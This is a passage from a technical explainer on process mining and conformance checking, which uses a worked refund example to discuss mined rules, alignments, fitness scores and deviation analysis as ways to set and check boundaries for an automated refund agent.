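At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the software drops the company's only written rule, even with the correct amount filled in. It keeps "N is the last activity", which no policy requires. Telling the customer may well be part of the job, but this rule would also stop the agent from adding a note to the file afterwards. The software also keeps a weaker version of the approval rule that lets the manager sign before or after the payment, so the agent could repeat the clerks' bad habit of paying before approval.

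A lower threshold would recover the real rule, but also worse ones. A payment follows in 87 of the 97 cases with a check, so "every check leads to a payment" has a confidence of just under 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent would get both this rule and the approval rule, so it could never decline a refund it had checked. The same choice of threshold arises in systems that generate agents from mined rules.

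*SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) noted that process mining has two definitions of support and confidence. In *Visual Drift Detection*, support is the share of activations that satisfy the rule, and confidence is that share multiplied by the share of cases with an activation. In the refund log, 88 of the 91 payments come after a check, so under these definitions the check rule has a support of 0.97 and a confidence of 0.87. The table uses the other definitions and has these two values swapped. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, an analyst would keep the check rule under the table's definition and drop it under the one in *Visual Drift Detection*.

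Other measures can help sort the candidates. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) includes lift, which compares a rule's confidence with how often its consequence holds overall. An approval comes before the payment in 23% of all paid cases but in 78% of the large ones, so the approval rule has a lift of 3.3. The rule "N is the last activity" has a lift of 1 because every case ends with N. An analyst who sorted by lift would see the approval rule first. But a lift of 1 doesn't prove that a rule is accidental, since a requirement that everyone always follows would also have a lift of 1.

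Lift also doesn't help with a rule that no case activates, such as a rule for refunds above 10,000 euros when no such refund has ever occurred. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* leaves the values of such rules undefined, while Norouzifar and colleagues' formula gives them a confidence of zero. An analyst who reads that zero as evidence against the rule would discard rules that protect against rare and expensive events.

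### Learning the 100-euro limit

The approval rules in the table took the 100-euro figure from the company's policy document. Decision mining can look for such a figure in the log. It finds the points in a process model where a case can take different branches and collects the data on each case that reached them. It then trains a classifier, usually a decision tree, to predict which branch each case takes. The condition it learns becomes a guard on that branch. ProM has a plug-in that does this with C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm.

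In the refund log, cases take different paths after the check. Excluding refusals, all 60 small refunds go straight to payment, while 21 of the 27 large ones go to a manager first and the other six go straight to payment. A decision tree that predicts approval above 100 euros and payment below is right in 81 of these 87 cases. It finds the limit despite the late approvals because it needs only a majority in each group, whereas the threshold of 0.9 required near-unanimity.

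The result improves further if the analyst first removes the variants with fewer than seven cases. In the remaining log, all 20 large refunds go through approval and none of the 60 small ones do. The filtered model with this guard matches the company's policy almost exactly: check the order, get approval if the amount is above 100 euros, pay once, notify the customer. So process mining can recover the right boundary from this log if the analyst already knows which filter to choose.

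The exact limit is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the largest refund without approval was 94 euros and the smallest with approval was 118 euros. Any limit between the two fits the data equally well. A tool that picks the midpoint would set the limit at 106, and the agent could then refund 105 euros without approval even if the real limit is 100. A policy change adds more uncertainty. If the limit was 200 euros until March and 100 afterwards, the tree has to learn from a log in which some 150-euro refunds needed approval and others didn't.

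Decision trees can also split on the wrong attribute. If one senior clerk handled all the large refunds, the clerk's name would predict approval as well as the amount does, but a rule about that clerk is useless to an agent. The reasons for refusals are even harder to learn. A clerk may have declined a request because the order was too old, but the tree cannot learn this if the log doesn't include the order date. With only ten refusals, it might instead split on an attribute that matches them by coincidence, such as the day of the week.

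### How far to generalise

Researchers usually judge a discovered model by four criteria:

- Fitness, or recall, is the share of the recorded behaviour that the model can reproduce.
- Precision is the share of the behaviour allowed by the model that also occurs in the log.
- Generalisation is how likely a new case of the same process is to fit the model.
- Simplicity is how small and understandable the model is.

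The number of reproduced cases in the earlier table is a crude measure of fitness, and the model from the full log scores perfectly on it. The model's precision is poor because it allows unlimited payments, while the log contains at most two. None of the four criteria measures whether the behaviour is permitted, so allowing late approvals raises a model's fitness just as allowing correct ones does.

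There is a trade-off between precision and generalisation, and the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the right balance. A classifier normally learns from examples both inside and outside a category, but an event log contains only things that happened. For example, the log has no case with the sequence R, C, A, A, P, N, in which two managers approve the same refund, and no case with R, C, D, P, N, in which the company declines a refund and then pays it. The first is harmless and the second is probably a mistake, but both are absent from the log. A model that allows only the six recorded variants forbids both sequences and a flower model allows both, yet each model reproduces all 100 cases.

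Forbidding an agent to do anything that isn't in the log soon becomes impractical. If a process has ten checks that can happen in any order, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, and no company has a log with all of them. A process with a loop has no longest trace, so a finite log can't contain every possible number of repetitions. The handbook compares a log to a short series of dice throws: 4, 5, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3. Every even number in it is followed by an odd one. Someone who knew nothing about dice could infer a rule from this, much as the software inferred "N is the last activity".

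One remedy is to label the recorded cases. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* uses each case's outcome label to guide the search for a model. An auditor could label the six late approvals as violations.

Another option is to make up the missing examples. Researchers can test discovery algorithms by simulating both permitted and forbidden traces and counting how many of the forbidden ones a model rejects. Similarly, a refund manager could write down twenty sequences that the agent must never follow. Any candidate model that accepts one of them needs correcting, however well it scores on the log.

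### Adding what experts know

Norouzifar and colleagues let experts correct a process model in plain language. An expert describes the process, and a language model turns the description into Declare rules, asking questions if something is unclear. A program checks that the rules have the right format and mention only activities from the log. It then calculates their support and confidence, and the expert decides which rules to keep.

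A version of the inductive miner called IMr takes the rules as input. At each step, IMr considers different ways of cutting the activities into two groups. It discards a cut if every model that could result from it would allow a trace that breaks a rule, then picks the remaining cut that fits the log best. In the refund example, the rule "no approval after a payment" would eliminate the parallel cut between A and P. The natural choice would then be a sequence with approval first, even though all six late approvals are still in the log.

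The framework uses only eight templates, and none of them can include an amount. If an expert says "a manager must approve before payment", the resulting rule might require approval even for a five-euro refund. The 100-euro condition would have to come from another source.

To test the translation, the researchers chose 31 rules for three processes: loan applications, farm subsidies and insurance claims. They wrote each rule in three different ways and gave the sentences to seven language models, either one at a time or joined into paragraphs. Recall here is the share of the 31 rules that a model found, and precision is the share of its proposed rules that were correct. These are results for three of the models when the prompt included examples:

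| Model | Recall, single sentences | Precision, single sentences | Recall, paragraphs | Precision, paragraphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The two stronger models missed very few of the rules in the reference set, but between a ninth and a quarter of the rules they proposed were not in it. A surplus rule can block an agent from doing legitimate work, so a person has to review the proposed rules. The test sentences were easier than most policy documents, because the researchers wrote each one to express a single rule.

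In a second test, the models received twelve sentences that were deliberately vague or didn't match the log, such as "A claim should not be subject to two conflicting actions", and were told to ask if anything was unclear. In almost every case, OpenAI's o3 asked a relevant question or didn't produce a rule. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 nano consistently produced rules anyway. A model guessing at this stage is worse than an agent guessing during a task, because the model's guess becomes a rule for every later run.

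The researchers then tried the framework at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, on a log of 144,046 claims. An expert described the process without having seen a discovered model. Before writing any rules, o3 asked six questions. One of them revealed that the expert had mentioned a step, "Unblock Claim 2", that didn't exist. The conversation produced 18 rules, but they hardly improved the model. Some covered things the algorithm could already find in the log, and IMr couldn't enforce others.

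Feedback on a finished model worked better. When the expert saw the model, they noticed that it allowed the agency to apply a certain block to rejected claims and to pay without a payment order. This led to six more rules, and a second round of feedback added another. The expert judged the new model closer to the real process, and it more closely resembled a normative model that UWV's experts had helped draw by hand. The case study gives no numerical score for the improvement. Still, it makes sense that people find it easier to spot a wrong path than to list every rule from memory, and this would probably be true of a refund manager too.

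Two gaps remained at UWV. The expert had said that an accepted claim leads to between one and three payments. The templates couldn't express a maximum of three, so the expert agreed to "at least one payment", which dropped the upper limit. For an agent that makes payments, the upper limit matters more. The final model also still allowed a claim to be unblocked without having been blocked, although the expert had ruled this out and o3 had written the rule correctly. The algorithm builds the model through successive cuts, and the two steps were too far apart for it to enforce the rule. A company that uses such a model should therefore keep the experts' rules as separate checks, because the model may not contain them.

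### Turning a model into formulas

A company could also translate a discovered model into logic, so that a program can prove what the model guarantees. Klimek and Witek (2025) automated this in *Logic Mining from Process Logs*. They ran the inductive miner on four logs and translated each part of the resulting process trees into a fixed set of temporal formulas. Two small teaching examples gave 36 and 64 formulas, and two real logs, one of hospital billing and one of loan applications, gave 354 and 361. The automated theorem provers Vampire and E then tested whether the formulas were consistent and whether they implied certain requirements.

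The specifications for the teaching examples were all consistent. For the repair example, the provers showed that every registered item eventually gets a simple or a complex repair. This guarantee no longer held when Klimek and Witek raised the miner's noise threshold to its maximum, which filters out more of the rare behaviour.

The real logs gave less reassuring results:

| Log | Noise threshold 0 | Noise threshold 0.25 |
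|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing | Consistent | Contradictory |
| Loan applications | Contradictory | Consistent |

Two of the four specifications contradict themselves, although Klimek and Witek take these experiments as confirmation that the method works on real data. Any requirement can be derived from a contradiction, so the requirements that the provers derived from those two specifications are meaningless. A contradictory specification would also be useless as a boundary for an agent, because no run could satisfy it.

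The formulas are also weaker than they appear. For a sequence of approval and payment, the translation requires only that an approval happens and a payment follows it. A case with a payment, an approval and another payment would therefore pass, even though the first payment had no earlier approval. One of the tested requirements is supposed to keep a company from both rejecting a request and paying compensation for it, but its formula forbids only doing both at the same moment, which can't happen in a log with one activity per step. Declare's NotCoExistence template expresses the stronger rule, forbidding the two activities in the same case.

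Rules can be consistent with each other and still make an activity impossible. Suppose that mining produces "every payment leads to a later approval" and "every approval leads to a later payment". Each payment must then be followed by an approval, which must be followed by another payment, and so on forever. Since a run has to end, the agent can never pay. A consistency test would not catch this, because a run that ends in a refusal, with no payments or approvals, satisfies both rules.

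Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes a way to find such dead activities. Software can turn each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule, and combine the automata into one. If the combined automaton accepts no trace, the rules contradict each other. To test whether payment is still possible, an analyst adds the rule "at least one payment" and checks whether the new combined automaton accepts any trace. This test would be worth repeating for every action the refund agent is supposed to be able to take.

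## Measuring how far a trace departs from a model

Once the refund company accepts a model, software can compare each recorded case with it, whether a clerk or an agent handled the case. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) groups the techniques into rule checking, token replay and alignments. Each takes an event log and a process model and returns a list of deviations and a fitness score between 0 and 1. The techniques can give the same trace quite different scores, and a trace with a high score can still contain a harmful deviation.

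### A Petri net for refunds

Token replay and most alignment methods use a Petri net as the model. A Petri net consists of places, transitions and arrows between them. A place stands for a stage that a case can reach, and a token in it marks that the case is there now. A transition stands for a step, and it fires when the step happens. It can fire only if every place with an arrow to the transition holds a token. When it fires, it takes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place its arrows lead to.

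This is the reference net for refunds:

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| R (receive the request) | Start | Received |
| C (check the order) | Received | Checked |
| A (get manager approval) | Checked | Approved |
| P (pay without approval) | Checked | Settled |
| P (pay after approval) | Approved | Settled |
| D (decline) | Checked | Settled |
| N (notify the customer) | Settled | Closed |

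A case starts with one token in Start and must end with one token in Closed and none elsewhere. The net therefore allows exactly three runs: R, C, P, N; R, C, A, P, N; and R, C, D, N. Once the company has paid, the token is in Settled and approval can no longer happen, which rules out the late approvals that the directly-follows graph allowed. If two steps could happen in any order, a transition would put tokens in two places, and a later transition would wait for both.

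Ninety of the 100 cases in the refund log follow one of the three runs. The other ten are the six late approvals, the three payments without a recorded check and the double payment.

### Checking rules

For rule checking, software derives rules that every run of the net satisfies and tests each trace against them. The refund net gives these five, among others, and Declare has templates for rules of this kind:

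- A case contains at most one payment.
- A check comes before any payment.
- No approval comes after a payment.
- No case contains both a payment and a refusal.
- A notification follows every payment.

Each of the three deviating variants breaks exactly one rule, and it is easy to see from the result which one. The scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the measure. Rehse and colleagues divide the number of violations in a trace by the number of rules and subtract that from 1, so each deviating case scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 and the log averages 0.98. The handbook by van der Aalst and Carmona uses the share of rules that every trace satisfies, which is two of the five, so the same log scores 0.40.

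The result also depends on the choice of rules. If the analyst adds "every case contains exactly one check", the trace R, P, N breaks two rules because of a single omission. A set of rules can also be incomplete. The trace R, C, A, N, in which a manager approves a refund that nobody pays, satisfies all five rules although the net doesn't allow it. The handbook notes that even fairly simple models would need an exponentially growing number of rules about pairs of activities to capture everything. Rule checking makes most sense when a company cares about a few specific requirements, such as a check before every payment.

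### Replaying tokens

Token replay runs a trace through the net, one event at a time. If a transition lacks a token, the software adds one so that the replay can continue, and counts it as missing. It counts any token left over at the end as remaining. The replay of R, P, N goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Produced so far | Consumed so far | Missing so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Begin | The software puts a token in Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
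| R | The token moves to Received | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P | Checked is empty, so the software adds a token there, and P moves it to Settled | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| N | That token moves to Closed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| End | The software removes the token from Closed | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The token in Received is still there, so one token remains. The fitness formula gives equal weight to missing and remaining tokens:

*fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining ÷ produced)*

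*= ½ × (1 − 1/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75*

The leftover token in Received and the missing one in Checked point to a problem at C, the only step between those places. By the same method, the late approval scores 0.833 and the double payment 0.857.

The extra tokens can hide later deviations. In the double payment, the second P leaves a second token in Settled. Suppose the clerk also notifies the customer twice, making the trace R, C, A, P, P, N, N. The second notification uses the spare token, so it replays as a normal step. The replay still has one missing and one remaining token, and the fitness rises to 0.875 even though the case now contains two mistakes.

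The score also depends on how the analyst draws the net. Some nets contain unlabelled transitions, which move tokens without standing for any recorded activity. If the refund net had one at the end, every replay would produce and consume one more token. R, P, N would then score 0.80 instead of 0.75, although the net would still allow the same activity sequences.

### Aligning a trace with the closest permitted run

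Token replay finds places where the trace doesn't fit, but it doesn't produce a complete run that the clerk could have followed instead. An alignment does. It matches the trace to a run of the model through three kinds of moves:

- In a synchronous move, the trace and the model take the same step.
- In a log move, the trace contains an event that the model run lacks.
- In a model move, the model run contains a step that the trace lacks.

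The alignment of R, P, N has one model move, on C:

| Trace | R | – | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model run** | R | C | P | N |

A cost function sets a price for each move. In the standard version, synchronous moves are free and each log or model move costs 1. An alignment is optimal if no other alignment of the same trace costs less. With these costs, fitness is:

*fitness = 1 − cost of an optimal alignment ÷ (length of the trace + length of the shortest model run)*

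The denominator is the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches. Every event in the trace is then a log move, and every step of the shortest model run is a model move. The shortest run of the refund net has four steps.

| Trace | Closest run | Deviation | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| R, P, N | R, C, P, N | Model move on C | 1 | 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 |
| R, C, P, A, N | R, C, P, N | Log move on A | 1 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.889 |
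| R, C, A, P, P, N | R, C, A, P, N | Log move on P | 1 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.900 |

The trace with the double payment has the highest fitness, although that error probably did the most damage. All three traces have one deviation, and this one scores best only because it is the longest. This is a serious problem for agents, whose runs can be very long. If the shortest permitted run again had four steps, a run of 100 steps with one unauthorised payment would have a fitness of 1 − 1/104, or 0.990.

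The score for a whole log is even less informative. It adds up the costs and the denominators of all cases, which gives 1 − 10/825 = 0.988 for the refund log.

The diagnosis of the late approval is also wrong. Because the closest run is R, C, P, N, the alignment marks the approval as unnecessary. But all six late approvals concern refunds above 100 euros, for which the company requires approval. If the company told its agent to avoid the reported deviation, the agent would stop asking managers for approval at all.

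Buyers of conformance checking software may not know which method it uses. Rehse and colleagues point out that vendors often treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and that it may not be possible to tell the technique from the results alone. For example, a score of 0.80 for R, P, N could come from the five rules or from a token replay with an unlabelled transition in the net.

Analysts can also use alignments to measure precision, the share of permitted behaviour that occurs in the log. At each event of a trace that fits, they count the activities the model allows next and how many of those occur in the log after the same preceding activities. After R and C, the refund net allows A, P and D, and the log contains all three. Everywhere else it allows only one activity, so the precision is 1. Suppose the company now lets the agent ask a supervisor after the check. Precision falls to 0.86 because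 no clerk ever recorded this step, even though a specification ought to cover when the agent should ask. A company should therefore not reject a boundary for an agent just because its precision is low.

### Setting costs by severity

The company doesn't have to assign every deviation a cost of 1. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) explains that costs can vary by activity because some extra or missing steps are harmless and others are serious. Suppose a log move on a payment costs 10 and all other costs stay the same. The double payment then has a cost of 10 and a fitness of 1 − 10/28 = 0.643, the lowest of the three.

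The other two scores change as well. The fitness of R, P, N rises from 0.857 to 0.938 because the worst case in the denominator now includes a high-cost payment move, even though the skipped check is as serious as before. When costs are unequal, it is better to look at the cost itself and the list of moves than at the fitness. A person has to set the costs, because an event log doesn't contain judgments of harm. That is a separate task from deciding whether a particular deviation was acceptable in its circumstances.

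No choice of costs can correct the diagnosis of the late approvals, because the net contains no amounts.

### Amounts and access rights

A data Petri net adds conditions, called guards, to transitions. *CoCoMoT* (2021) computes alignments for such nets. The refund net needs just one guard, which lets payment without approval fire only if the amount is at most 100 euros.

With this guard, a late approval of a 140-euro refund no longer matches R, C, P, N. The closest run is now R, C, A, P, N, at a cost of 2:

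| Trace | R | C | – | P | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model run** | R | C | A | P | – | N |

The fitness falls from 0.889 to 1 − 2/9 = 0.778, which is lower than the double payment's fitness at unit cost. The diagnosis is now useful too, because it shows that an approval was missing before the payment. But the score for the whole log only drops from 0.988 to 0.981, even though more than a fifth of the large refunds were paid before anyone approved them.

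The guard has to influence the choice of the closest run. Some methods align the activities first and only then check the data. For the late approval, the first stage would choose R, C, P, N and report an unnecessary approval, and the second would then report that the payment lacked a necessary one. Considering activities and data together avoids this contradiction.

Software can detect other violations only by combining several records. In an example from van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, a bank manager opens a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity. The event log has no record of this because the manager performs no activity in the process. The access log records it, but the entry looks normal because managers may read applications. A check must combine the two logs to find that the manager read the data without working on the case. The same check would be useful for an agent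 that has permission to read every customer's orders but should open only those it is working on.

A log's data are sometimes uncertain, for example when a system stores only dates. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022) looks for the best alignment across all the definite traces that an uncertain trace could stand for. If a 140-euro refund was approved and paid on the same day, one of these traces has the approval first, so the cost is 0. This result assumes the order that favors the clerk. An auditor would also want to know the cost if payment came first, which is 2.

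### Finding the cheapest alignment

Software usually finds an optimal alignment by combining the trace and the net into one larger net, called the synchronous product. Each state of the product records how much of the trace the software has processed and where the tokens are. For R, P, N there are four possible positions in the trace and six places in the refund net, so the product has at most 24 states. Each move leads from one state to another and has a cost. An optimal alignment is a path with the lowest total cost from the state with nothing processed and a token in Start to the state with everything processed and a token in Closed.

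The most common search algorithm, A*, can find a path with the lowest cost without visiting every state. It adds the cost of reaching a state to an estimate of the remaining cost, and always continues from the state with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path it selects has the lowest possible cost. For the trace R, P, N, this path takes R in both the trace and the model, then C in the model only, then P and N in both.

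Several alignments can have the same lowest cost but different meanings. Suppose a case has the trace R, C, N, with no payment and no refusal. The alignment can add either a payment or a refusal, at a cost of 1. A missing payment may mean that the company still owes the customer money, while a missing refusal probably means only that the clerk forgot to record a decision. If a program reports only one of these alignments, the choice is in effect arbitrary.

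The late approval also has a tie, between two alignments with a cost of 2. The alignment with the guard keeps the payment in place and moves the approval earlier, while the other keeps the approval in place and moves the payment later. Both show that the order was wrong, but in the first the error appears as a missing approval and in the second as an unauthorised payment. According to van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, an extension of A* can return all optimal alignments, but it needs much more memory.

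Parallel steps make the search much harder. If a process has 30 checks that can happen in any order, any combination of them may already be complete, which gives more than a billion possible states. Schwanen and van der Aalst proved how hard the problem is for different types of models:

| Type of model | Finding an optimal alignment |
|---|---|
| Sound nets in which a single token moves from place to place | Polynomial time |
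| Process trees in which each activity appears only once | Polynomial time |
| Process trees in general | NP-complete |
| Safe and sound workflow nets | PSPACE-complete |
| Petri nets without restrictions | Ackermann-hard |

A net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token. It is sound, roughly, if a case can always reach a proper end and every transition can occur in some case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Ackermann-hard problems are much harder, because no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the time they take.

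The refund net belongs in the first row because every transition has one place before it and one after. The trees from the basic inductive miner belong in the second row because the algorithm divides the activities until each stands alone. A company that mines its model this way therefore avoids the worst cases, at least when the model has no data conditions. Schwanen and van der Aalst leave the effect of data on complexity to future work, and van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook warns that data and staff roles make the problem considerably harder in practice.

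### Following several objects

If an agent handles several refunds in one run, activity names can't show whether an approval and a payment belong to the same refund. Object-centric alignments compare the histories of several connected objects with the model together. *Object-Centric Alignments* (2023) extended the synchronous product to nets with different types of tokens, such as orders and products. The places in these nets distinguish tokens only by type.

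*Object-Centric Conformance Alignments with Synchronization (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2023) shows how this can hide a mistake. A shop receives one order for product 1 and another for product 2. Both customers pay, and the staff pick both products but ship product 2 with the first order and product 1 with the second. Since each order goes out with a product, the earlier method finds an alignment with a cost of 0.

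Gianola and colleagues solve this by letting a token hold a pair, such as order 1 and product 1. The shipping transition accepts a product only together with the order it belongs to, so the swapped shipments no longer fit the model. To compute the alignment, they translate the problem into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions.

Their nets can require products to leave with their own order, but they cannot directly require an order to wait until all its products are ready. Alignments can still enforce this, because a complete run must bring every object to its final place. If a product left behind in the warehouse has no other way to get there, the model run must ship it with the rest of the order.

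The refund agent could make the same mistake as the shop. Suppose it gets approval for refund 17 and then pays refund 18, both above 100 euros. If the net treats the whole run as one case, checking the run against it would show no deviation, because an approval comes before a payment. Adding refund numbers to the net's tokens would let the check show that refund 18 has no approval.

### When the log or the model is wrong

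A deviation shows only that the log and the model disagree. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025), in *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections*, treat both as imperfect descriptions of a real process that nobody can observe completely. How an analyst reads a move depends on which description they trust:

| Move | With full trust in the model | With full trust in the log |
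|---|---|---|
| Model move on the check | The clerk checked the order, but the system didn't record it | The clerk didn't check the order |
| Log move on the second payment | The log contains a payment that never happened | The company paid twice |

Analysts can build this trust into the cost function. If they trust the model more, they assign model moves a lower cost than log moves, which favors alignments that assume missing events. If they trust the log more, they do the opposite. This can change which alignment is optimal, but it doesn't determine which explanation is right for R, P, N. That trace has only one optimal alignment, and its model move fits both explanations regardless of its cost.

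Full trust in the model is particularly risky if the model is normative, because the analyst is then assuming that everybody followed the rules.

Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes a more general approach, in which the analyst assigns the log and the model each a trust value between 0 and 1. Software looks for a corrected log and a corrected model that agree as closely as possible. The more the analyst trusts one of them, the less the software may change it. Full trust in both gives ordinary conformance checking, while full trust in the log and none in the model gives process discovery.

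Automatically correcting either the model or the log would be dangerous for the refund company. If the software repaired the model to fit the log, the agent would be allowed to repeat every mistake in the log, as with the inductive miner's model of all 100 cases. If the software repaired the log instead, it would insert a check into three cases and have to invent a time and an employee for each. An auditor who later read the repaired log would find records of checks that may never have happened.

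The company also doesn't have to trust every part of a log equally. It might trust its payment records but have doubts about when managers click the approval button. To locate such problems, Sommers and colleagues propose relaxed alignments, which can match an event for some of the objects involved and not for others.

In one of the paper's examples, a courier hands a package to a colleague at the end of a shift. The model has no step for this and requires the first courier to deliver the package. An ordinary alignment rejects the whole delivery event because the courier is different. A relaxed alignment matches the event for the package and the depot and marks the change of courier separately. This assumes that an event is more likely to have happened if more of its objects fit the model. The assumption seems reasonable for deliveries but is weaker for refunds, where a fraudulent payment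 could have a valid order and customer but the wrong bank account.

### Tests with planted deviations

With real logs, researchers rarely know why a deviation occurred, so they can't tell whether an alignment explains it correctly. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen had this problem with data from Omron, a manufacturing company. A deviation could mean that an operator was doing several jobs at once or had taken over someone else's role, or that the system had recorded the wrong time. They therefore built a test in which they knew the cause of each deviation, described in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025).

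The researchers began with a model of a fictional package delivery service. They added unusual behaviour, such as couriers skipping the doorbell, and, separately, recording errors, such as a missing event. Then they simulated event logs from the changed models. Because every simulated event came from a known transition, they could trace each deviation to its cause. Many earlier tools instead change a finished log, for example by deleting random events, which breaks the link between the log and the behaviour behind it.

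The researchers compared three methods on twelve small logs, each with two packages and one planted problem. The first method aligns each object separately, the second aligns all objects together, and the third is the relaxed version of the second. In one log, the planted problem was an unclear order of events, which doesn't count as a deviation in an alignment.

| Method | Deviations found, out of 11 | What it could explain |
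|---|---:|---|
| Each object separately | 8 | It usually found the responsible object, but missed problems in how objects interact |
| All objects together | 11 | It often listed every object involved without showing which one was responsible |
| All objects together, relaxed | 11 | In 8 cases, both the responsible and the affected objects were correct |

The separate alignments missed a package that overtook another in a queue, a van that left before it was full, and a courier who worked on several deliveries at once. In each case, every object's history looked normal on its own. This suggests that checking an agent's refunds one at a time won't reveal a problem with how it moves between them.

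The relaxed method did best, but the researchers who tested it also developed it, and their twelve logs with one problem each are much simpler than a company's records. It was also the slowest method for most of the planted problems, with computing time growing exponentially from separate to joint alignments and again from joint to relaxed ones.

All three methods failed to explain one of the recording errors. A customer ordered home delivery and the courier correctly rang the doorbell, but the system had recorded the order as a depot delivery. Every method treated the recorded order as correct and the doorbell event as the mistake. An optimal alignment is the explanation with the lowest total penalty for deviations, which in this case was wrong.

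Different causes can leave the same log. The loading event is missing whether a worker forgets to load a package or loads it while the scanner is broken. Sommers and colleagues list the first as a problem in the behaviour and the second as a problem in the recording, but no algorithm can tell them apart from the log and the model alone. The refund company's three payments without a recorded check are ambiguous in the same way, unless another record, such as the order system's access log, shows whether anyone opened those orders.

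## Separating exceptions, variants and violations

Ten cases in the refund log deviate from the reference net. Before the company can use them to set limits for its agent, somebody has to find out why they happened. A deviation can have several kinds of explanation:

- Recording error: the work followed the model, but the log misrepresents it.
- Model error: the model forbids something the company wants, perhaps because it is out of date.
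- Exception: the model leaves the behaviour out, but it was acceptable in the circumstances.
- Workaround: an employee deliberately left the prescribed path to get the work done.
- Violation: an employee broke a rule that applied to the case.

The term workaround describes the employee's intention, so a workaround can also be an exception or a violation. For example, if a company's approval program is slow in the afternoon, a clerk might phone the manager, pay the refund and ask the manager to click the approval button later. The customer gets the money the same day, but the company has no record of approval when the payment goes out. The agent shouldn't copy this workaround, but the company can learn from it that its approval step is too slow.

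*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of recording error: logs that lack whole traces, traces that lack events, and events that lack details. At the refund company, these could be a refund that a clerk paid in cash and never logged, a check that left no recorded event, and an approval logged without the manager's name.

An error that affects every case is easy to mistake for normal behaviour. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, found that arrival and triage were exactly one second apart in all 1,754 hospital stays, evidently because the system writes both records together. Yet two of the ten most common variants, covering 43 cases, have a vital sign check between arrival and triage. Staff can't measure vital signs within a second, so the order of the recorded events in these cases doesn't reliably show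 the order in which the work was done.

### A procedure for judging deviations

Conformance checking treats all these deviations alike, and analysts usually judge them case by case without a fixed method. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) proposes five steps in a fixed order, and the analyst stops as soon as one of them determines the deviation's category.

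| Step | What the analyst considers | Possible result | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log error | Data quality | False alarm (log) | Filter out |
| 2. Model error | Whether the model is correct and suits this log | False alarm (model) | Filter out, and correct the model if necessary |
| 3. Exception | The type of case, and circumstances outside the organisation's control | Exception | Filter out, or consider adding it to the model |
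| 4. Impact | Compliance, outcome, performance and standardisation | Neutral | Ignore |
| 5. Reaction | Effectiveness and cost of a reaction | Reaction-inefficient, positive or negative | Ignore, adopt or prevent |

The first three steps apply to deviating cases one at a time. In the third step, for example, an invoice model may require a purchase order, but tax payments never have one, so the rule doesn't fit them. A supplier's failure or a new regulation can also justify a deviation, but perhaps only until the organisation has had time to adapt.

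From the fourth step on, the analyst groups similar deviations, because a single case may be due to chance. The impact includes possible future effects as well as those that have already occurred. Standardisation is one of the factors because every extra path makes planning and training harder. Grohs and colleagues describe an invoice case in which the company skipped the step "Receive Payment". This saved time but defeated the purpose of the process, so they classify it as negative and suggest that the software enforce the step.

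To build the framework, the researchers searched 5,196 papers and kept 32, which yielded 23 factors and 63 often overlapping categories. Six practitioners then thought aloud while they judged four deviations in a fictional procurement process, and a focus group of three researchers suggested further changes. The final version has eleven factors and seven categories. The factors don't include the employee's intention, because people with good intentions can't always foresee the consequences of their actions. The framework therefore has no separate category for workarounds, which analysts judge by their effects.

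Eight other practitioners, with an average of 14.6 years of experience in process analysis, applied the resulting framework to deviations from four fictional processes. None reported a missing factor or category, and they mostly reached similar judgments. At first, most judged a deviation by intuition and only then applied the framework, which sometimes revealed a step they had forgotten. One asked for tolerance levels to allow for normal variation. Others wanted to look beyond a single process, since a deviation that is harmless in one process may cause trouble further along.

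These interviews show that experienced analysts find the procedure natural, but not that it leads to correct judgments. Grohs and colleagues couldn't score the answers because the descriptions left too much open to interpretation. The participants also received the context of each case in writing, whereas a company would have to collect it first.

Two of the recommendations need changing for an agent. An analyst looking for problems can filter out exceptions, but an agent will meet them again and needs instructions for handling them. The "reaction-inefficient" category is also based on people doing the work. A manager may reasonably ignore a harmful shortcut that one clerk takes twice a year, because retraining everyone would cost more than the damage. But an agent could take that shortcut in every case, and a runtime check to prevent it might cost almost nothing.

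### The ten deviating refunds

Each of the three deviating variants has an innocent and a harmful explanation. The log would look the same under both.

| Variant | Innocent explanation | Harmful explanation | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, P, A, N (6 cases) | The manager agreed by phone before the payment and clicked the button later | The clerk paid first and counted on getting a signature | A message from before the payment in which the manager agrees |
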